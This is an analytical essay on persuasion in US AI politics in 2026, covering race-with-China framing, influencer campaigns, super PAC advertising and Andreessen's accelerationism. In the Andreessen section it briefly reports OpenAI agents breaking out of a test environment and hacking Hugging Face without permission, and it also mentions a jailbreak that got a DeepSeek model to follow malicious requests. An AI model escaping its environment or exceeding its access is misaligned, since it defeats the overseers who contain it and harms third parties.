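The argument came up again in September. On the 12th Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who wanted "some guardrails" but worried about losing America's edge over China. At the end of the month Trump and company leaders signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

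### Fear of China in place of fear of AI

Race framing is a fear appeal, even when it is meant to lower concern about AI. The audience hears that rules against one danger, an AI accident, will bring on another, a Chinese victory. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm behind stopsb1047.com, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." Someone who accepts this will probably worry less about accidents without having learned anything about how likely they are.

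Fear of a Chinese lead may well be proportionate by Noggle's test. But a threat from China doesn't make an untested model any safer, so a speaker who uses that fear to displace fear of AI still has to show that the fear of AI was exaggerated, or at least that it matters less.

The officials in Gorin's example frightened the public to pass a bill, while the people behind stopsb1047.com did so to stop one. Under the swap test, anyone who complained that supporters of SB 1047 were scaring Californians with a speculative catastrophe should have had the same complaint about the website, which also warned of a speculative catastrophe.

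It is less clear how well the tactic works. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The failure of the ten-year ban suggests she exaggerates. Transformer's evidence on this point consists of interviews and examples. To measure the effect on voters, a researcher would have to show two groups the same safety bill, add the warning about China for only one group, and compare how many people in each support the bill.

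The argument depends on three claims: that China is racing towards the same goal as the United States, that regulation would slow the United States down enough to matter, and that coming second would be a disaster. If any of these is false, opponents of a safety rule need a different argument.

### Is China in the same race?

On paper, the Chinese government has other priorities. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, the strategy focuses on spreading AI applications through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, which falls well short of announcing a Manhattan Project. Beijing also has not centralised the country's computing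 power, as a serious state-led drive for AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, has raised around $2 billion from investors, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued in an earlier paper, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains a similar argument, that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

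Chinese companies are harder to fit into this picture. The heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes at length from a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published in September 2026. Liu expects AI to match him at the work he loves within a year, but he keeps going because other companies' models would end his career anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He adds that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This sounds like a race, though the competitors he mentions are companies, not governments. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race," but thinks Americans make too much of the idea.

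Chinese models are also close behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts American models at least several months ahead. Abiri, using 2025 figures, reports that the performance gap shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Some American companies already build on Chinese models. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that Perplexity, an AI search company, offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. In August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reports an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies, which suggests that American business has a use for these models.

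Chinese companies are good at building AI, and some of them want AGI. The Chinese state, as far as its published plans show, mostly wants AI put to practical use. This supports part of the argument, because if Chinese companies kept improving for purely commercial reasons, a long American pause would still let them take the lead.

Beijing's intentions matter more to whether China would slow down too, a question that race framing usually leaves out. A government that mainly wants to use AI in its industries gives up less by accepting limits on superintelligence than one whose strategy depends on building it. In September 2026, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Even Anthropic, which is critical of the Chinese government,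 accepts that more and more researchers in China's AI laboratories and policy circles worry about safety. The spokesman's remark is not an offer of a treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody in Beijing would consider one.

Talk of a race may also help start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge University with the same worry. There is already a little evidence of harm. The American AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It came out while Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese participant there said it made things very hard for people in China trying to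 argue for safety guardrails.

### What a safety rule would cost

How much a rule shortens America's lead over China depends on whether it delays only the release of new models or also the work on the next ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies release a new generation of models every four months and Chinese companies match each one six months later. If a rule holds back every American release by a month but lets work on the next generation continue, the lead drops from six months to five and stays there. If the rule also stops that work until the review is over, each generation takes five months, and the lead is gone after six generations, or two and a half years. In the order he signed in June, Trump asked for a delay before release, so the order looks like the first kind of rule.

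This sum probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that Chinese companies would improve just as quickly whatever American companies did. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company that copies the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), China is also pursuing its own AI governance, so American companies are not the only ones with rules to follow.

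Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. This is less convincing, since much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and his remark that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" seems to overstate their role. One of the reviews he cites finds that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That more modest claim is enough to answer stopsb1047.com.

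Some worries about slowing AI development are respectable. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former policy fellow with a Democratic-led Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea." She also thought it could greatly reduce innovation and speed if the government took too long. The slowdown Lifland wants would last many years and use up any lead American companies have now, unless China slowed down too.

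David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, answered the chief executives' calls for regulation in September by telling them to slow down on their own. If they didn't want superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest course was for them "to agree not to build it." He may only have wanted to embarrass them. But if a slowdown required by law would give China the lead, so would one the companies agreed to themselves.

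### What coming second would mean

Anthropic's paper makes the most detailed case that a Chinese lead would be terrible. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. The Chinese military is already buying commercial Chinese models, including some from DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also points to its own model, Claude Mythos, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

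The paper also gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When an American government centre tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Ding has studied how general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread, and he doubts that a lead in building models turns into power so quickly. He says electrification took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also thinks China is bad at spreading new technology, despite its plans. China has strong cloud companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate.

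Ding is less persuasive about timing. He jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away," and one of his readers complains that he hardly considers AI that speeds up its own development. Mythos is also a problem for his argument, because in computer security, at least, a lead of a few months can matter. In April 2026, according to Binkley and O'Brien, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to it, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ding replies that AI may help defenders as much as attackers, and the Firefox example gives that some support.

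Even if a Chinese lead would be very bad, the argument against regulation has to weigh that harm against the harm regulation would prevent. Suppose that a safety rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent and raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 21 per cent. Because the rule removes two percentage points of one risk and adds one of the other, it does more harm than good only if a Chinese lead would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. With different numbers, the rule could easily do more harm than good. The claim "Whoever wins AI wins" excludes this comparison because it assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told interviewers that without a mutual slowdown "we risk running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous."

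### Race framing from people who fear AI

Some of the people most worried about AI have done as much as anyone to spread the idea of a race. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy," in which a group of democracies would build AI quickly and deny their rivals advanced chips. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar construction programme. Soon after, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

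Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and is 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. In the other, it fails to act, China draws nearly level, and authoritarian governments set the rules. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was again urging tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap.

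On its website, Andreessen Horowitz treated the race with China as a reason to do without SB 1047. Anthropic says that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate, for fear of falling behind, and it sees that reluctance as a danger. It wants to hold China back so that democracies have a comfortable lead and time to set rules. This plan works only if somebody is willing to give up part of the lead for the sake of caution. Trump also said in September that winning would help with the risks, but he gave no sign of wanting to do this.

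Ding accuses the paper of something close to manipulation, though he doesn't use that word. Anthropic tells policymakers that they have only a short time to act, and in his view the company does "not quite manufacture a state of emergency but strategically deploy one." He objects that it offers a false choice between democratic AI under Anthropic's leadership and authoritarian rule. He thinks the company can get away with weak assumptions because people outside the field trust its technical knowledge, and that many of the people who could challenge it now work there or hope to.

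Chinese state media were harsher. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it appeared the week of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. After Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world," Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed the claim to Anthropic's business interests. The foreign ministry spokesman who called for cooperation also complained of "fearmongering," according to the Associated Press. A day earlier, a top Chinese security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold other countries back.

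Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because controls on chips and copying would handicap its competitors. That doesn't mean Amodei is insincere. He has been making the argument since at least 2024, and it fits what he says elsewhere about authoritarian governments.

Ding's criticism has more substance, but not all of it is justified. He accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence, yet the paper answers the familiar objections that export controls push China to make its own chips and force its researchers to become more inventive. It also acknowledges that estimates of the American lead are uncertain. His complaint about the false choice is stronger. Anthropic calls the two futures hypothetical, but it also says that "either democracies or authoritarian regimes" will shape the norms of AI. This leaves out the possibility that the two countries might agree to slow down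 together, or that the United States might get far ahead and then lose control of what it had built. Four months later, Amodei himself was arguing for a global slowdown.

### The five questions

The claim that "SB 1047 would let China take the lead" is misleadingly incomplete. It omits how long safety tests would take and how large the American lead was, so nobody can tell from it whether the tests would have let China take the lead. Trump's explanation in May is incomplete in the same misleading way, since the scheme he was objecting to was voluntary. Anthropic's paper includes far more of the relevant facts but leaves out the possibility of a joint slowdown.

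The evidence about surveillance, hacking and lax safeguards supports some fear of a Chinese lead. But that fear is no reason to be calm about AI, because none of the evidence bears on whether American models are safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI make their case under their own names, so readers can take their commercial interests into account. The American Edge Project is more open to criticism because viewers can't tell from its name that Meta funds it.

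Framing AI as a race with China puts more pressure on dissenters than calling AI inevitable does, because it can make supporters of regulation look disloyal. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it." Trump called the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Chinese propaganda about data centres may exist, but pointing to it doesn't answer anything Sanders proposed, and legislators shouldn't have to prove their patriotism before they can ask for safety tests.

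Anthropic makes many claims that its audience can check, and Ding examined seven of its assumptions one by one. By contrast, a Californian who read that SB 1047 would help China could only have asked how long the tests would take and how far behind China was.

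## Paid influencers and election advertising in 2026

When Anthropic publishes a paper warning about China, readers know who is trying to persuade them. In 2026, some Americans heard similar warnings from influencers they followed for parenting tips, who didn't disclose who was paying them. AI money also paid for election advertisements that didn't mention AI. The main complaint in both cases is concealment, so they are a good test of the covert influence account.

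### The Build American AI campaign

In early May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the nonprofit Build American AI was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China. Build American AI is an arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise unlimited money for advertising it runs independently of candidates. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the technology industry, reprints long excerpts from Lorenz's article in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

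The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, influencers worked praise for American AI into their usual posts about family routines or getting organised. One woman who posts about family life and children's sport explained in early April how AI helps her stay organised, and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US." Another told her 412,000 Instagram followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and jobs.

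The second phase was about China. SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Build American AI supplied sample lines, one of which begins, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US." The speaker then worries that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs, and says she is for "Team USA." The organisers encouraged influencers to talk about this during everyday tasks such as cooking or childcare. An SM4 employee told Lorenz the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans.

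The first recruits were mostly left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family. A briefing document shows that Build American AI then wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers. Some creators refused because the emphasis on China made them uncomfortable.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's main donors, but OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational connection with the super PAC and had given it no money. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business website 虎嗅网, reports this denial and treats such distance as a familiar way of protecting a company's reputation. That may be so, but the denial also shows that the Tech Oversight Project's headline, which calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded," wrongly attributes Brockman's donation to OpenAI. Andreessen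 Horowitz did give money.

### What an advertising label leaves out

Both of the women who praised American AI labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI. The omission would hardly matter with most products, because viewers of a labelled shampoo video can guess that the shampoo company paid for it. When a mother explains that AI keeps her organised, viewers would naturally guess that a company with an app to sell had paid her, and few would think of a political network that opposes AI regulation.

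On the covert influence account, a label like this doesn't clear the campaign of manipulation. Viewers could see from it that somebody was paying to influence them, but not who or why. They could not easily have found out, since Lorenz herself first heard of the campaign when SM4 invited her to join it. Bělohrad's variant of the account fits the campaign even better, because the sponsors hid that they intended to change viewers' minds about AI policy.

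The script also misleads viewers about the speaker. "I just learned" is true in a way, since the influencer may well have learned it from the script. But her followers would take it to mean that an ordinary mother with nothing to gain had come across news about China and started to worry. On the trickery account, this belief is faulty even if everything she says about China is correct.

In the campaign's defence, the creators were free to refuse, and those who accepted may have agreed with everything they said. Paying influencers is also not unique to AI campaigns. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, describe a complex and opaque industry behind what looks like grassroots content. California's campaign-finance regulator investigated posts by influencers who had not disclosed that Tom Steyer's campaign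 for governor paid them, then closed the case without fines. Build American AI's creators at least used a label, so they disclosed more than some other paid influencers did.

*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by the AI industry watchdog Model Republic, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Most gave no sign of it, though they could easily have done so, as one did by marking a post as an advertisement and naming Build American AI. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, found the posts by following shortened links through a tracking address that he connects with the marketing firm Urban Legend. This is good evidence of a common organiser, though it doesn't show who paid for each campaign. Urban Legend declined to comment.

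Most of the articles attacked AI companies as "woke," defended the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China, or argued against regulation in other ways. Only three took a cautious or pro-safety line. Urban Legend's influencers were defending chip sales to China in the same year that Build American AI was paying other people to voice fears about China.

### Leading the Future and its two audiences

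Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. In its announcement, it openly promised to fight policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

The super PAC Leading the Future funds election advertisements that run under other groups' names. Koltai (2026) traced the payments through federal election filings in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a study for the investigative group Bellingcat. Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders had given Leading the Future a total of $125 million. It had paid out about $52 million, mainly to other super PACs that run the advertisements. Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters,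 and American Mission, which addresses Republicans, each got $20 million.

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the November midterm elections and found that the advertisements often do not mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior."

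In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) added up the spending of Leading the Future's network and its main rival, the Public First network, which wants tighter AI rules. Together they spent $50.7 million on primaries, of which $21.3 million (42 per cent) went on supporting or opposing one candidate in a New York Democratic primary, Alex Bores. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races.

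Sledge's explanation is that the groups had discovered how much the public disliked AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog on money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centre construction. This would also explain why advertisers avoid the subject, but it is inferred from where the money went, and there are other reasons to stay out of close races. Other donors spend heavily in them, so an extra million buys less, while the winner of a primary in a safe seat will almost certainly vote on AI bills the following year. Sledge also compares the AI groups with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions in 2024 helping allies in both parties and punishing opponents. The AI groups may have copied its method because it seemed to work.

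### Advertisements that never mention AI

An advertisement that never mentions AI can hardly manipulate voters about AI, if that means changing what they believe or feel about it. Hearing that Chris Gober is a "MAGA warrior" may change how someone votes, but it doesn't make them calmer about AI.

Suppose two candidates for the same nomination both support a popular tax cut, but only the first wants safety tests for AI. An AI company's super PAC runs an advertisement praising the second for supporting the tax cut. A voter who wants both the tax cut and the tests hears nothing about the first candidate and votes for the second, without knowing that she has voted against the tests. Everything she heard was true, but the omission misled her because the tests are the only issue that separates the candidates. It is hard to see what the advertisement has done wrong to a voter who doesn't care about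 AI.

The funder's position is harder to defend. By Dowding's conditions, honest persuaders offer the reasons that convinced them. Outsiders can usually only guess what those reasons were, but here the same donors paid for advertisements praising one man for fighting MAGA and another for fighting on its side, and they can't have found both reasons convincing. Leading the Future presumably backed both men for their views on AI. Candidate Green did much the same to get her emissions rules.

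Political campaigners can reply that they have always talked to voters about what voters care about. A union that wants a particular labour law may well run advertisements about hospitals. Leading the Future also announced its aims in advance, and a voter who starts from the name Think Big can trace its money through two sets of public filings. This makes its advertising less covert than an influencer's post that names no sponsor. Still, hardly anyone will look, because nothing in a video about MAGA suggests a connection to AI.

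Critics can therefore fairly accuse the funders of these advertisements of hiding from voters what they want the votes for, but the broader charge that the advertisements manipulate opinion about AI is mistaken.

### Public First Action

The swap test can compare Leading the Future with a real counterpart, Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the rival network. Like Leading the Future, it funds separate super PACs aimed at the two parties. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that their advertisements, too, presented candidates as supporters or critics of Trump to suit the audience, and didn't mention AI. Anyone who thinks Leading the Future deceived voters in Utah has to think the same about Public First Action in Texas.

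Public First Action is also well funded. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) gives its total at the end of June, and Anthropic gave it $20 million more three weeks later. Some of its persuasion openly targets one party, though the subject is not partisan. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes an effort to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. Choosing an audience and talking to it about AI is not covert.

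Public First Action's donors are harder to trace than Leading the Future's. A super PAC has to name its contributors, but a "social welfare" nonprofit like Public First Action does not. A voter can eventually trace Think Big's funding to Greg Brockman, but one who looks up Defending Our Values may not get past Public First Action unless the donor has announced the contribution.

Anthropic announced its gifts, and in July it put the total at $40 million. It said that the money was for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). The figures are consistent with this, because Public First Action has passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs and had raised more than $60 million from other donors by the end of June. But Anthropic's money pays for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund, which leaves those donors more money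 for elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC network.

### Paid creators who warn about AI

AI safety groups hire influencers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about extinction risk, sponsored an episode of SciShow, YouTube star Hank Green's science channel. The episode drew 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000.

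SciShow seems to have disclosed more than the mothers on Instagram did. Even a hostile forum commenter, corbin, says that one of Green's videos credits ControlAI. But viewers may not learn much from a sponsor's name. A blogger at fromjason.xyz complains that Green's audience wouldn't learn from his videos that many people regard such warnings as a scheme to give a few billionaires control of AI. It would be unreasonable to expect Green to present his sponsor's critics' theories, but "ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI" would be more informative than the name alone. Viewers might also assume that Green shares his sponsor's fears. He told the newspaper that he takes them seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us."

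Other groups pay creators to cover a subject rather than follow a script. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean either jobs or catastrophe. Creators could reach their own conclusions, but those who decided there was nothing to worry about might not expect to be invited back.

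The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, uses a method closer to Build American AI's. In February it publicly launched a campaign called Protect What's Human (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Combs (2026) puts the campaign's budget at $8 million. According to 虎嗅网, the public relations firm running it recruits builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos, pays them by the piece, and doesn't mind how few followers they have. Both groups evidently think the public will trust ordinary people more than lobbyists.

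The institute says it wants to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks," but the narrator of one advertisement asks whether young Americans will still grow up with friends, mentors and first dates. This subject has a tactical advantage, because the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and relationships. If the institute chose to talk about first dates only because extinction worries the public less, it broke Dowding's rule, as Leading the Future did. But it may well care about both, and its viewers at least know that it is asking them to support AI regulation.

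The worst allegation on this side comes from Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes science videos. She said in September that a lobbying organisation had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would soon destroy humanity. As 虎嗅网 retells it, the offer came with a script, papers to cite and instructions on how frightened to look, and the organisation wouldn't reveal who was funding it. She refused. This is one person's account of an unnamed group, but if it is accurate, the sponsor was concealing its identity from the speaker as well as from her audience.

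### The "Data Center Bandwagon" network

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published by OpenAI in June, described a covert campaign from China that the company called "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English-language comments and comic strips about how data centres were raising household electricity bills. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and a set of apparently fake accounts posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories.

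Build American AI gave a script to real mothers, who could turn it down and who had reputations to lose. By contrast, the Chinese operators made up the Americans who delivered their message. The audience could not know that these speakers didn't exist or who was behind them, so this is covert influence under any interpretation. But real Americans were already making the argument about electricity prices, and the links let readers check it.

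OpenAI has an interest in this story because it needs data centres and its president funds a network that warns about China. Outsiders can't inspect the accounts it banned. OpenAI describes AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership," which is the industry's usual argument for building more. But it also calls the debate legitimate and reports that most of the posts got little or no reaction, with no sign that they spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The finding of little reaction is easy to believe, because a company trying to discredit its opponents would have gained more from reporting that the campaign had worked.

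The report partly supports Doug Kelly's claim that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centres, but not his suggestion that Bernie Sanders had been fooled by them. The propaganda came from a few accounts with almost no readers, and was not the reason people objected to their electricity bills.

Chinese state media have made similar use of an American influence campaign. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented Lorenz's findings about Build American AI as evidence that the United States exaggerates the threat from Chinese AI. The outlet belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious motive for making this argument, but that doesn't make Lorenz's findings wrong.

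Fake accounts have also helped the industry. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes thousands of posts that promoted Nvidia and opposed chip export controls, and traces them to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The posts suited Nvidia, but that doesn't prove Nvidia paid for them, any more than the Chinese posts prove that local opponents of data centres asked for help.

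### The five questions

| Question | Build American AI's influencer posts | Candidate advertisements from both networks | "Data Center Bandwagon" posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleadingly incomplete? | Yes, the sample script passes off a sponsor's message as a personal discovery | Yes, for voters who would choose differently if they knew the candidates' views on AI | Yes, about who is speaking; the linked news stories were genuine |
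| Does the emotion fit? | Some worry about China is reasonable, but the script gives no evidence for it | They aim at feelings about Trump, not AI | Some annoyance about electricity bills is reasonable |
| Source or aim hidden? | Both, despite the advertising label | The aim is hidden; the source takes some tracing | Both, along with the speakers' real identities |
| Penalises dissent? | Slightly, since "Team USA" implies that critics are on the other side | No pressure on people who disagree about AI | No pressure on people who disagree about data centres |
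| Reasons the audience can check? | Almost none | Some about the candidate, none about AI | Yes, through the links |

The Chinese posts do best on the last question, because a reader who followed the links could have learned something true about electricity prices. They do worst on the third, because the people who supposedly wrote them did not exist.

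## Andreessen's manifesto and the claim that delay costs lives

Leading the Future's advertisements rarely explain why anyone should want AI to advance quickly. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm helps fund them, explained why at length in two essays from 2023. He is probably the best-known accelerationist, meaning someone who thinks AI development should go faster and that slowing it does harm. He thinks that if AI is slowed, people will die of things it would have cured or prevented.

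### Two essays from 2023

Andreessen (2023) opens *Why AI Will Save the World* with the benefits he expects from AI. Every child will have a tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love," and every scientist, artist and political leader will have a tireless assistant. Wages will rise, and the arts will enter a golden age. Generals with AI advisers will make fewer mistakes, so fewer people will die in wars. People will be able to take on the task of curing all diseases. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children."

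Andreessen doesn't put a number or a date on any of this. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, complains that Andreessen counts only the successes of human intelligence and leaves out the instruments of destruction it also produced. Jacobs finds the passage on war especially naive, because countries at war often want to kill many people and would use AI to do it.

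Andreessen then goes through five dangers and dismisses four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In the version on the website of his firm, a16z, he answers that existing laws cover their crimes and that defenders can use AI too.

Andreessen's main argument against extinction risk, only a few lines long, is that AI is code that people own and control, and that it "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, any more than a toaster is. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder by a fellow investor, calls this a remarkable number of questionable assumptions for one short sentence. Later events have weakened the argument. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated to break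 out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face without permission. A program evidently doesn't have to be alive to pursue something its owners never asked for, though the incident doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

The other essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), came out on 16 October and reads more like a creed, with most of its statements beginning "We believe." Andreessen believes that everything good comes from growth, and that only technology can sustain it, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He also believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If someone blocks an AI that could have prevented a death, he calls that death "a form of murder." His examples of what AI can fix are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

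Under the heading "The Enemy," Andreessen lists stagnation, central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle, among other things. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a risky technology. He blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which he calls "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" in his lifetime. He also says a "mass demoralization campaign" has gone on for sixty years under names such as "existential risk," "tech ethics" and "risk management."

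### Accelerationists after the manifesto

A month later, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism. The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Fortune (2023) took the post as confirmation that Andreessen saw the dispute as one between accelerationists and doomers.

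The founders of Mechanize made a more sober version of the case in October 2025, arguing that delaying automation would postpone cures and abundance. Andreessen's firm still promotes his version, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about the essay. His newer statements sound milder, at least in the firm's summaries. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he traced many common fears to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. Four days later, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and poor infrastructure for holding back progress, though the summary doesn't mention deaths.

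In September, while Dario Amodei was at a conference in San Francisco repeating his call for a slowdown, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the opposite advice. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him as saying "Run as fast as you can."

### Three manifestos compared

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with two other texts. One is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI will cause human extinction. The other is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose founders care more about the harm AI does now. The paper compares the texts on four dimensions: the future each describes, the winners and losers it predicts and the values it favours, its view of science and technology, and its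 view of how much choice people still have.

MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless countries agree to halt or strictly limit its development. DAIR wants communities to be free to refuse harmful technology. Andreessen expects abundance, and in his account entrepreneurs and engineers drive progress while regulators and sceptics get in the way. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that he discredits cautious people by associating them with Luddites and communists. MIRI's criticism of people is milder, and it complains that AI companies and researchers are not treating the problem seriously.

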